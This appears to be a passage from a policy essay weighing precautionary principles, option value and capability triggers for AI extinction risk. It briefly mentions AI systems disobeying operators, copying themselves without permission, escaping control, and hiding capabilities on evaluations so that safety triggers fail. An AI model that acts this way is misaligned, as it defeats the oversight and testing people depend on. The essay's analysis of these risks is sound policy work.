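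Most versions have the three parts that Neil Manson identified: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge and a remedy. Sandin and colleagues add a fourth, the force of the remedy, since a principle can make an action mandatory or merely permit it. The table fills in the three parts for AI. The strong version adapts a formulation from the philosopher Daniel Steel, which Boyer-Kassem (2017) quotes in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*

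| Part | Weak version | Chappell's premise about neglect | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Extinction or permanent loss of human control | Human extinction or disempowerment | Extinction or permanent loss of human control |
| Knowledge | Signs of a threat, without scientific certainty | A credible near-term risk | A scientifically plausible mechanism |
| Remedy | Governments may not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Urgent investigation and investment in precautions | Developers must stop the work or sharply restrict it |

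Chappell's premise has the same three parts, so it is also a precautionary principle. It is stronger than the Rio version because it requires action, but the action is fairly mild.

### Trivial or paralysing

Critics say that the weak versions are trivial and that nobody can obey the strong ones.

A rule against waiting for certainty is useful because people sometimes argue for delay on the ground that the evidence is uncertain, even though hardly anyone believes that people should wait for certainty before they take precautions. In 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador told climate negotiators that small island states couldn't wait for conclusive proof, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us." The evidence that humans were warming the climate was weaker then than it is now.

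A more recent case is the California bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes an objection from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that the bill would make developers engage in "speculative fiction" about nightmares with "no basis in reality". If the objection is that nobody has proved the danger, the weak version of the principle rules it out as a reason for delay. If the objection is that there is no evidence of danger at all, the weak version doesn't apply, because there is no threat to be uncertain about.

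The weak version of the precautionary principle answers fergusq's remark about the burden of proof, but not his claim that safety research can't work yet. It supports only cost-effective measures, and a measure that doesn't work isn't cost-effective.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued the other half of the dilemma in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He wrote, in a passage Ahteensuu quotes, that a strong principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates", because regulation always creates risks of its own. In 2002, for example, Zambia refused thousands of tons of American maize because it probably contained genetically modified kernels. The World Health Organization predicted that at least 35,000 Zambians would starve if the country couldn't find more food.

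A pause in AI development raises the same problem. The strong version in the table requires developers to stop work on ASI because there is a plausible mechanism by which it could cause extinction. But Bostrom has described how a pause could also make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by moving the work to the military or to less careful developers. If that mechanism is also plausible, the principle both requires and forbids a pause.

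Ahteensuu replies that no standard version of the principle requires people both to act and not to act. The conflict arises when the mere possibility of harm is enough to trigger the principle, because every option carries that possibility. He would apply the principle to precautions as well as to the activities they restrict, but only where the harm is plausible. With that limit, the principle can support safety testing without also forbidding it, since it is hard to see how a test would cause a catastrophe. It doesn't clearly do the same for a pause, because Bostrom's mechanism is at least as plausible as many accounts of how an AI system would seize power.

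Ahteensuu also rejects the demand that developers prove their products safe, because nobody can show that an activity will never cause harm. A developer can at most show that the activity lacks the particular harmful effects that assessors have thought to look for. A regulator could reasonably ask an AI company to show that its system doesn't copy itself without permission, but not that it will never do harm.

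### Five charges

Sandin and colleagues defend the principle against the charges that it is vague, absolutist, likely to increase risk, a mere value judgement, and unscientific. They partly concede that it is vague, because it lacks the court cases and official guidance that make up for loose wording in older rules. They propose specifying the damage, the evidence required, the measures, and how binding those measures are. The strong version in the table still needs to be made more specific, since "sharply restrict" could mean anything from a licence to something close to a ban.

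They illustrate absolutism with an imaginary food dye, R&D Orange No. 17, that has a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of giving a person cancer over a 70-year life. If all eight billion people alive ate it throughout their lives, it would be expected to cause less than a billionth of one case. A principle that banned the dye would be absurd. To avoid this, they say the principle should require a stated degree of evidence, ignore probabilities below some threshold, or both.

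Officials need less information to apply a threshold than to calculate expected value, because they only have to know whether a risk falls above or below it. But with AI, advocates of precaution and skeptics would disagree about even that, so they would be arguing about the probability again, as they would under Price's "big bang, low bar".

Precautions can increase risk. A ban on pesticides may protect the environment but cause crops to fail. Sandin and colleagues answer that this happens when people frame the decision too narrowly, and that an expected-value calculation that left out the harvest would also be flawed. But they admit that the precautionary principle can lead people to focus on one conspicuous threat and forget the others.

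Sandin and colleagues' replies to the last two charges are the most useful in the dispute about AI. Two officials can agree on what the same studies show and still disagree about how much evidence they need before acting. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure we need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Scientists generally worry more about announcing an effect that doesn't exist, while a regulator may worry more about missing a real poison. Waiting for scientific proof is therefore as much a value judgement as acting before there is proof, and a skeptic who demands proof that AI is dangerous can't justify that standard by science alone. Sandin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the precautionary standard is right.

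### Proportionality

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Steel tried to escape the dilemma by requiring proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend against a precaution it also recommends. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass that test.

Suppose that a plausible mechanism for catastrophe is enough to trigger the principle. Safety tests, public reports and research into control then pass the consistency test, unless somebody finds a plausible way for them to cause a catastrophe. The worry that safety research speeds up AI development by making AI more useful might be one such way. An industry-wide pause fails the test if Bostrom's mechanism is plausible, because the principle would then recommend against the pause too.

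A supporter of a pause could raise the required level of knowledge by counting a mechanism only if people have already seen signs of it. She could then argue that AI systems have disobeyed their operators, while no pause has yet driven the work into secret military laboratories, and the pause could pass. But there has been no industry-wide pause in which anyone could have seen such an effect, so her rule favours the pause partly because nobody has tried one.

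Proportionality therefore removes the contradiction and supports the cheap measures with little argument. The break-even figures led to roughly the same conclusion, although Steel's test doesn't require putting a value on a life. To decide on a pause, people still have to compare the evidence for two dangers.

### The best worst case

Another repair uses the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is far too timid. Somebody who followed it would turn down a free holiday because the plane might crash. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, proposed that people should follow it only under these conditions:

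1. They have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to distrust the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have worst cases that they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The condition about probabilities fits the views of Cowen and of Narayanan and Kapoor better than it fits Chappell's 1% figure. If those critics are right to distrust the estimates, there is one less objection to considering the worst case instead.

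The condition about gains matters most for a pause. Funding research means giving up little, but a long pause could mean giving up cures and longer lives. Jones's figures suggest that many people would accept a considerable risk to get these benefits, so we can't say they care little about them. Gardiner's principle therefore supports funding research much more clearly than it supports a pause.

Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, but maximin favors a pause only if pausing rules extinction out. During a pause, humanity might still die out because a secret project built ASI anyway, or because of some other disaster that AI could have prevented. If extinction is the worst case whether or not we pause, maximin ranks the two options equally.

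The demand for realism is supposed to settle which of these outcomes count. In *The Limits of Precaution*, Hansson (1997) studied maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and concluded that people have to exclude far-fetched scenarios, but that a principled cutoff is hard to find. The problem is worse for maximin than for expected value. Suppose ASI could cause extinction and a pause could not, so maximin favours the pause. If we also count the possibility of a hostile alien fleet that only ASI could defeat, the pause could end in extinction too, and maximin no longer favours it. In an expected-value calculation, a sufficiently improbable fleet would make almost no difference.

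We could exclude the fleet because, unlike AI risk, it has no specific evidence to support it. But "realistic" then sets a minimum probability, much as "at least 1%" does in Chappell's argument. A rule for people who have no probabilities must still specify which outcomes are too improbable to consider.

Hansson adds that "local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness". The race between AI companies could be an example, if each company thinks the worst case is a reckless rival building ASI first.

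### Risks that nobody agreed to

Some critics question whether safety should come before gains at all. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss the "proactionary" view, whose supporters want society to promote innovations and learn from the mistakes. These supporters think the precautionary principle favours the status quo, although a world without some new technology may be much worse than a world with it. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar accept that caution isn't always part of a good decision, since we admire heroes for taking terrible risks.

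They think the case is different when people impose a risk on others who haven't agreed to it. UNESCO's version of the principle covers "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain", and they follow writers who explain "morally unacceptable" in terms of consent. On this view, a person may choose to play Russian roulette with her own head but not with somebody else's, even if the gun has millions of chambers and a great many people would benefit.

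This reason for precaution is not part of the basic argument. Someone who thinks building ASI is a good gamble could still object that a few companies have no right to take that gamble for everybody.

Applied strictly, though, the rule forbids too much. It would forbid driving, because every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it. It would also forbid a pause in AI development, which imposes a loss without consent on patients who would have lived if AI had found a cure in time. The need for consent is a strong reason to let the public decide, through governments, how much risk AI companies may take, but it doesn't determine how much risk governments should allow.

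### Peterson's proof

In 2006 Martin Peterson, one of the authors of the reply to the five charges, argued that the precautionary principle can't serve as a rule for choosing between actions. He calls outcomes "fatal" if they are bad enough to trigger precaution, and he assumes that people can compare likelihoods without being able to put numbers on them. He then proves that these four conditions contradict one another:

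- If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other act, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- If a lesser benefit becomes more likely in relation to a greater one, some non-negligible fall in the relative likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people should not prefer the other.
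- People can rank all the acts in a consistent order.

Two imaginary plans for AI roughly illustrate the conflict. Plan A will probably cure many diseases, but it carries some risk of extinction. Plan B is more cautious and will probably cure fewer. Under the trade-off condition, some reduction in the risk of extinction would make B exactly as good as A. But if that reduction is large enough to count under the precautionary condition, B is better than A, so the two plans can't be equally good.

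Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but rejects its premises. He points out that Peterson's conditions require a complete list of possible outcomes, while many writers think the principle matters most when nobody can make such a list, as seems to be the case with ASI.

He also criticizes Peterson's wording of the precautionary condition, under which we compare only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In an invented example, a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant can use one of two methods. Method Y kills the team in one situation, which has a 10% chance. Method X kills the team in six other situations, each with a 4% chance, or 24% in total. Under Peterson's condition, we would compare 4% with 10% and choose X, although any cautious person would choose Y. Adding up the chances would fix this, but it wouldn't solve the problem with plans A and B, because each has only one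 fatal outcome.

The most important reply to Peterson concerns trade-offs. Boyer-Kassem says that people who accept the precautionary principle believe no benefit can make up for a fatal outcome, so they have no reason to accept Peterson's condition that a large enough benefit can. This position is consistent but demanding. Its holders must refuse any non-negligible increase in the risk of extinction, even in exchange for a cure for every disease. Some people would accept that for extinction, but hardly anyone treats ordinary fatal risks this way. People build roads, for example, knowing that some drivers will die on them.

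Boyer-Kassem claims only that the proof fails, and he conjectures that a coherent precautionary rule for choosing actions is possible. The proof doesn't apply to the Rio Declaration, which doesn't rank actions.

### A legal duty to regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They say the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now covers health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment. They add that the human right to life requires states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. Because many leading experts warn that AI could cause extinction, they conclude that states must regulate it without waiting for scientific agreement.

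Parts of this have precedents. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The UN Human Rights Committee has considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead and has endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental dangers.

But these precedents are about the environment, and Druzin and colleagues cite others that are less favorable to precaution. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognized the precautionary principle as general international law. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach to a river treaty did not reverse the burden of proof. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate" risk to someone's life. A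 court might or might not extend the environmental precedents to AI.

Even if the duty exists, it may not be very demanding. A state might satisfy a duty of due diligence by investigating the danger and requiring tests, which is close to what Chappell asks for. Druzin and colleagues go further and say that governments should keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects, including the existential threat. Nobody fully understands the effects of any powerful technology in advance, so this rule would amount to a ban. A rule about sales also wouldn't prevent a system from escaping control while its developer was still testing it.

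They also quote two objections to precautionary regulation of AI. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, while there is no consensus about existential risk. He would postpone regulation aimed at that risk until regulators know more. They might not know enough in time. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, warned in 2019 that precautionary policies based on "exaggerated fears" would limit innovation and economic growth.

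The benefits we can be fairly sure of come from systems much like today's, while the benefits of ASI are as speculative as its dangers. McGinnis's argument therefore works against rules that would hold back ordinary AI, but much less well against rules that cover only the most powerful systems. Castro and McLaughlin are right that restrictions can be expensive, but their view that the fears are exaggerated is a claim about the evidence, and they need to defend it.

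Druzin and colleagues reply that McGinnis relies on Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle, but Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. His Anti-Catastrophe Principle lets regulators leave a large margin of safety against a potentially catastrophic risk when nobody can assign it a probability, though they should choose the least costly means. Druzin and colleagues think AI qualifies. But nobody can assign a reliable probability to the alien fleet either, so Sunstein's principle also needs some way to tell which catastrophes deserve a response.

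The lawyers and their critics therefore disagree less about the principle than about whether the danger is credible enough for it to apply. A precautionary principle can establish who has to produce evidence and prevent officials from using a lack of proof as an excuse for inaction. But it provides no way to determine which dangers are credible, and most skeptics reject the basic argument because they doubt that this one is.

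### Resilience instead of restriction

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) offers a policy for people who can't agree about AI risk. It argues that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, and that governments should aim for resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Its proposals include accident reporting rules, whistleblower protection, early warning systems, research on risks, and better defences against cyberattacks. It opposes restricting powerful AI to a few developers, partly because those developers would become single points of failure.

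Most of these measures are precautions too, and they would be useful even if ASI never arrived. They also help with dangers that nobody has thought of, because good monitoring may catch the damage early. Nobody can invoke the precautionary principle against a threat until someone suspects it. Ahteensuu reports an objection from the lawyer Daniel Bodansky that the principle would probably not have prevented the damage from CFCs, the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, because people thought they were harmless when they first came into use.

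Resilience works less well against the catastrophe Chappell has in mind, because humanity can't recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that warning systems and better defences may stop a small failure from growing into a large one. That answer is more convincing if AI develops as slowly as they expect, since governments would then have years of smaller accidents to learn from. If ASI arrived within five years, the first serious failure might cause extinction.

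## Acting now or waiting for evidence

Governments can learn from small failures before they face a large one only if they have enough time. So it matters to the basic argument that dangerous AI might arrive soon, not just that it is possible. Astronomers could keep observing the asteroid 2024 YR4 because the possible impact was more than seven years away. If it had been due the following week, officials would have had to act on the estimated 3.1% chance of impact.

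Even when a danger is far off, there may not be time to wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if we knew that aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today, because we might need all thirty years to prepare. For deciding whether to wait, a danger is "soon" if it may arrive before people have had time to learn about it and respond.

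### The value of keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a government that has to decide whether to develop a piece of wild land. It can develop the land now, or wait until it knows more about what the land is worth in its natural state. It can't undo development. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model for two periods. Let B₁ be the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, with 0 for preserved land and 1 for developed land. Let θ be whatever the government doesn't know yet, and let E stand for expected value. The two choices are worth

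preserve now: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

A government that preserves the land can choose the better use once it knows θ, but it cannot undo development.

Suppose developing a piece of land would bring $1 million now and $6 million later, while preserving it would bring nothing now and, with equal chances, either $10 million or nothing later. Preservation is worth $5 million later on average, less than the $6 million from development, so a government that looked only at averages would develop at once and expect $7 million. But by waiting, it can preserve the land if preservation turns out to be worth $10 million and develop it otherwise, so it expects (10 + 6) / 2, or $8 million. Without the chance to learn, waiting would be worth only $6 million. Economists call the $2 million difference the "quasi-option value" of waiting, and it doesn't depend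 on any dislike of risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have ignored this value and used the averages.

A close parallel in AI is a company's decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The company can publish withheld weights later, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. This favours waiting, as long as the company will learn something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assume information arrives with time whether or not the development goes ahead. That may not be true of AI, because outside researchers can examine published weights more thoroughly than a system they can only use through a website, and people discover many of a system's faults by using it. The less anyone would learn while the company waits, the weaker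 this reason for waiting is.

The same mathematics can also count against precautions. Fisher shows that the model of the wild land is equivalent to a model of a firm that is considering building a factory but may do better to wait until it knows its product's price. A government considering a new agency or a ban can be in the firm's position. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible too, for example when it requires equipment with only one use.

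Rules can also outlast the reasons for them, as the lifetime bans on blood donation did, though some are easy to lift, as the biologists' pause of 1974 was. A pause in AI development might be as easy to end, but ending it would not bring back anyone who died because it delayed a cure. Extinction is more final than any of these losses, since a later government can at least repeal a bad law.

### Does expecting to learn favour caution?

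Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that the prospect of better evidence justifies more caution in the meantime only under fairly restrictive conditions. They compare two economies that use a potentially toxic product, such as asbestos. The damage depends on how much people have used in total. Both economies face the same risk, but people in only one of them expect scientists to learn more about it.

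The people who expect to learn more have a reason to put off sacrifices, because they can later match their efforts to the size of the danger. Gollier and colleagues call this "learn then act". But they also have a reason to cut back now, because a plan that leaves so much to later news makes the future riskier, and careful people set something aside for a risky future. That strategy is "act then learn". Where v is the utility of consumption in the later period, the prospect of learning leads to earlier precautions only if

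−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

The left side is "prudence", which measures how strongly people save when their future income becomes less certain. The expression in brackets on the right is their absolute risk aversion. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is constant, the condition holds only when that coefficient is below 1. Jones used coefficients of 1, 2 and 3 in his AI calculations. At 1, the prospect of learning makes no difference, and at 2 or 3 it is a reason to do less now.

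People with a coefficient of 2 may still have good reason to take precautions. The result is only about how much the prospect of news changes the best level of precaution, and that level may be high to begin with. The model also leaves out the possibility that matters most for ASI, which is a disaster that strikes before the scientists report. In the model, the damage comes only after they report, when people can still cut back.

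### A two-period example

Suppose that a danger is real with probability m. If it is real, it has probability q of striking before the evidence confirms it. A precaution costs c and removes a fraction r of the loss, L. People can take the precaution now, or wait and take it only if they learn that the danger is real.

If they act now, they pay c whatever happens, and if the danger is real they lose the part of L that the precaution doesn't remove. Their expected loss is

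c + m(1 − r)L

If they wait and the danger strikes early, they lose all of L. If it is real but strikes late, they pay c in time and lose only (1 − r)L. If it isn't real, they lose nothing. Their expected loss is

mqL + m(1 − q)(c + (1 − r)L)

Comparing the two, acting now is better when

m × q × r × L > c × (1 − m × (1 − q))

The left side is the loss the precaution would prevent when waiting is a mistake. The right side is what people expect to save by waiting, since they would take the precaution only if the danger is real and hasn't already struck.

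When m is 0.1, r is 0.5, L is 1,000 and c is 5, acting now and waiting are equally good if q is about 0.09. If q is 0.2, the left side is 10 and the right side is 4.6, so people should act now. If q is 0.02, the left side is 1 and the right side is about 4.5, so they should wait.

| | Expected loss if q = 0.2 | Expected loss if q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 55 | 55 |
| Wait for evidence | 60.4 | 51.5 |

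In both cases the precaution easily passes the ordinary expected-value test, because m × r × L is 50, ten times its cost. So a precaution can pass this test and still be worth postponing. Two people can agree that advanced AI has a 10% chance of being disastrous but disagree about whether to act this year, because one expects advanced AI in three years and the other in fifty.

The example assumes that evidence will eventually reveal the truth, that people will then act on it at once, and that the precaution will cost as much and work as well later as it does now. It also assumes that waiting does no harm unless the danger strikes early. Changing these assumptions can change the conclusion. For instance, if q is 0.02 but the evidence would wrongly reassure people about a tenth of real dangers, waiting has an expected loss of about 56, and acting now is again the better choice.

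### Will anyone sound the alarm?

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that we can't count on such evidence. He thinks there will be signs that AGI is close, but that people will be able to dispute every one of them until somebody builds it. He compares the signs to smoke coming from under a door. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups didn't report it, even when they were coughing. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care did so only 10% of the time.

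Yudkowsky thinks these students were more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting their time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but people leave when they hear one because they know everyone else has heard it too. He expects no equivalent alarm for AGI.

He also gives examples of experts who didn't see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.

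He chose these examples because the experts were wrong, and he acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. So the examples show that experts can miss an imminent breakthrough, but not how often they do. But his prediction that disagreement would continue has held up well. Mathers and fergusq have seen the same rapid progress and still disagree about whether it has much to do with AGI.

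But people don't have to wait until everyone agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026 while others were still arguing about the danger, and a government can act on evidence that its critics reject. So q is lower for a single government than for a treaty that every major country has to sign. If Yudkowsky were completely right, q would be 1 and there would be nothing to gain by waiting. A precaution would then have to pass the ordinary test of whether m × r × L exceeds c, and his argument doesn't show that any given precaution does.

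The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks and about which safeguards work comes slowly. Governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act on weak evidence, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

Hansson (2004) identified ten fallacies that are common in public debates about risk, and two of them are ways of avoiding this dilemma. The "proof-seeking fallacy" is to conclude that nobody should act against something because science hasn't proved it dangerous. The "delay fallacy" is to conclude that nobody should decide yet because we will know more later. In excerpts that the climate scientist Curry (2013) reproduced on her blog, Hansson explains that we can always expect to know more later, so the same argument can justify putting off a decision forever.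 Meanwhile the problem may get worse, and research may fail to settle the question or raise new doubts.

Yudkowsky noticed something similar among donors to his research institute. People who planned to give "next year" were quite often still planning to give "next year" a year later.

Waiting isn't always a fallacy, as the example with a q of 0.02 shows. But someone who wants to wait should be able to say what we are likely to learn, roughly when, and how much could go wrong before then. Curry adds that each of Hansson's fallacies has a converse. Here, the converse would be to argue that we must decide now because later may be too late. It is also true at every stage that later may be too late, so this argument could justify any precaution.

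### Preparing for the wrong technology

Opponents of early action usually reply that nobody knows what to prepare for. A government that regulated AI in 1985 would probably have written its rules for expert systems, programs that followed instructions engineers had collected from human specialists. It might have required developers to publish every instruction, which nobody can do for a neural network.

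How much this matters depends on whether people can start again with a different precaution. Suppose a precaution taken now is useless if the danger comes late, and people must then pay c again for a suitable one. Acting now is better as long as m × q × r × L exceeds c. If q is 0.2, the comparison is 10 against 5 instead of 10 against 4.6, so the change hardly matters. The early precaution only has to work against a danger that comes early, which would probably come from systems like today's.

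The reply is much stronger against measures that are hard to replace. Suppose q is still 0.2, but waiting would lead to a precaution that removes 60% of the loss instead of 50%. If people who act now can't switch to the better precaution later, waiting has an expected loss of 52.4, against 55 for acting, so even this modest improvement is worth waiting for. Research money is fairly easy to redirect, and a legislature can give a reporting rule an expiry date. A treaty that defines which AI systems are dangerous would be much harder to change, since the countries that benefit from the old definition could block a new one.

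### When the last warning was wrong

Skeptics can also point out that people have wrongly predicted the imminent arrival of advanced AI before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Scott Alexander replies to arguments of this kind in *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024). He imagines a patient who wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that it may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies. Alexander concludes that if something is bound to happen eventually, a warning that it may happen now isn't a failed prediction just because it doesn't happen this time.

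Suppose the lethal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 mg. The first dose, 100 mg, then has a 5% chance of killing the patient. If he survives each dose, the risk from the next is about 8% at 250 mg, 14% at 500 mg and 33% at 1,000 mg. The doctor's first three warnings seemed wrong, but the fourth deserves the most attention, partly because the dose increases by a larger amount each time. The steps in AI development also get bigger, because companies often train a new model with several times as much computing power as the last.

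But the story assumes that there is a lethal dose. That is a reasonable assumption for a drug, since almost anything is poisonous in large enough amounts, but skeptics dispute whether AI will ever reach a level at which people lose control of it. Even if such a level exists, it may be far beyond anything people will build, just as a lethal dose of 50 grams wouldn't matter to a patient who never needs more than one gram. The doctor's advice could also be bad even though none of the warnings was a failed prediction. If 500 mg was needed to cure the disease, a patient who listened to the first warning would have stayed ill.

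How much a failed warning should lower our trust in a forecaster depends mostly on how confident the warning was. Suppose a skeptic gives some event a 1% chance of happening within a decade, a cautious forecaster gives it 10%, and a confident one gives it 90%. The probability that the decade passes without the event is then 99% for the skeptic, 90% for the cautious forecaster and 10% for the confident one. If the event doesn't happen, that result favours the skeptic over the confident forecaster by 9.9 to 1, but over the cautious one by only 1.1 to 1. The evidence would favour the skeptic over the cautious forecaster by two to one only after about seven such decades.

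Time that passes without ASI should also make us less sure that it is coming, but the effect is slow at first. Suppose that somebody gives ASI a 90% chance of arriving within twenty years, spread evenly over those years. After ten years without it, she should give it an 82% chance of arriving in the ten that remain. After eighteen, she should give it a 47% chance of arriving in the last two. Yet over the same period, her estimate for the coming year alone should rise from 4.5% to 8% and then to 24%. She can reasonably become less sure that ASI is coming and more worried about next year. (This depends on her having set a deadline. If she keeps moving it, other people have good reason to stop listening.)

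The relevance of a past warning also depends on what it was about. OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 over concerns about uses such as misinformation. Nothing terrible followed, but that is very weak evidence about whether a much more capable system could escape human control. Simon's mistake is more relevant. He was too quick to extrapolate from early successes, and people who extend METR's trend line for several years may be doing the same. His mistake doesn't count against the test results themselves, because he had no equivalent data.

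A warning may also have prevented the disaster it was about. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong. We can't tell from this alone whether the warnings were exaggerated or the repairs worked. But countries such as Italy and South Korea reportedly made much less effort than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests the warnings were somewhat exaggerated. Nobody will be able to make that comparison for ASI, since a loss of control in one country could affect every country.

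### Agreeing on a trigger

People who disagree about acting now could still commit in advance to a particular response, such as stricter security or a pause, if tests show that AI systems have reached a particular level of capability. Both sides can accept this, since people who think the danger is remote don't expect the commitment to take effect and people who think it is close do. The commitment would also supply some of what Yudkowsky says is missing, because people could respond to a publicly agreed alarm without looking foolish.

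In the example, such a commitment means waiting with a lower q, because people who have already agreed on a response can act faster. Suppose that q would otherwise be 0.2, and that preparing the commitment adds a loss of 1 but reduces q to 0.05. The expected loss is then about 54, slightly lower than for acting now (55) and much lower than for waiting without a commitment (60.4). But if the trigger comes later and q falls only to 0.1, the expected loss is about 56.5, and acting now would have been better.

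How early the trigger has to come depends on how fast AI improves and how long the response takes. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows tenfold a year, as recent reports suggest, a response that takes a year to organize has to begin when systems can handle tasks a tenth as long as those that would make them dangerous. A response that takes two years, because a legislature has to pass a law, has to begin when they can handle tasks a hundredth as long. The systems may seem harmless at that stage, and skeptics will say that the trigger amounts to precaution without evidence.

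Setting a trigger very low can make it harder to get agreement on the next one. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict requirements for models trained with as few as 10²³ arithmetic operations. By one estimate, Meta had already passed that level with Llama 2, which it had released for anyone to download. Critics have cited thresholds like this as evidence that people worried about AI raise false alarms.

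Triggers also rely on measurements, which may fail when people need them most. METR has already had trouble measuring long time horizons, and early in 2026 a trigger set at a week's work would have been very hard to apply. A system might also score below its true ability, because the testers didn't know how to get the best out of it or because it was hiding what it could do. The company that runs the tests may have the most to lose if the trigger is reached, and it can then argue that the threshold was a mistake. An outside body with full access to the systems would be harder to persuade, but it would need the legal power to enforce the response. Governments would have to grant that power before there was agreed evidence that they needed to.

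## Why skeptics are not persuaded

Chappell usually can't tell whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk disagree with him about the facts or about how to decide, and he finds both positions unreasonable. Commenters on his post give two other reasons for rejecting the argument. They say that precautions are too costly or don't work, and that the people giving the warning can't be trusted. A skeptic can hold several of these views at once. The commenter fergusq thinks that artificial superintelligence is very unlikely to come soon, that safety research is useless and that AI companies have every reason to lie, so changing his mind about one would leave the other two.

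### Four kinds of skeptic

Skeptics who put the probability far below 1% reject one of Chappell's factual premises. fergusq rejects the claim that ASI has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. Vasco Grilo, who puts the probability at one in ten million, could accept that claim but reject the premise that nobody can be confident of survival, because he is confident of it. Chappell says that "reasonable uncertainty" should allow for 1%, but this gives fergusq no new information about AI. Emphasizing the stakes doesn't help either, because the number of people a disaster would kill affects how much we should care about a given probability of it, not how likely it is.

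Some people hear "ASI might arrive within ten years" as a prediction and think they have answered it by saying it probably won't. Chappell's distinction between "will happen" and "has a credible chance of happening" should change their minds without new evidence, by showing them that they have confused two claims. "Probably not" is compatible with a 1% chance, or even a 30% chance. The distinction doesn't persuade fergusq, who understands it and still gives a lower probability.

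Skeptics who refuse to act on unreliable or tiny probabilities can accept all the factual premises and still reject the principle that credible risks call for precautions, at least where nobody can say how credible the risk is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to explain why a single probability may be the wrong tool. Suppose one side has a star, two are blank, and you haven't seen the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one star. If they ask whether a star could come up, 4/6 is reasonable, because four sides might have one. In one branch of mathematics, the lower figure is called "belief" and the higher one "plausibility", and the gap between them shows how much you don't know.

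A skeptic might put her belief in an AI disaster at zero and its plausibility at 30%. Chappell's 1% is then just one number between them, and she has no reason to prefer it to the others. She still has to decide what to do. If she acts only on belief, she will ignore every danger that has no precedent, but if she acts on plausibility, she will have to prepare for the alien fleet too. She can't use the basic argument to choose, because it starts from a probability that she refuses to give.

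Other skeptics accept that there is a risk but think precautions are useless or cost too much, so they deny that a credible risk is enough to justify investing in them. None of Chappell's premises shows that the precautions would work. David Mathers, drawing on Thorstad, adds that preventing an AI catastrophe may achieve little if something else will destroy humanity within a few centuries anyway. If other dangers had a 20% chance of destroying humanity in each century, escaping AI would gain it about five more centuries on average, not the millions of years that some longtermists hope for. This matters much less to someone thinking of the eight billion people alive now, nearly all of whom will be dead within a century whatever happens, than to someone who mainly wants to protect future generations.

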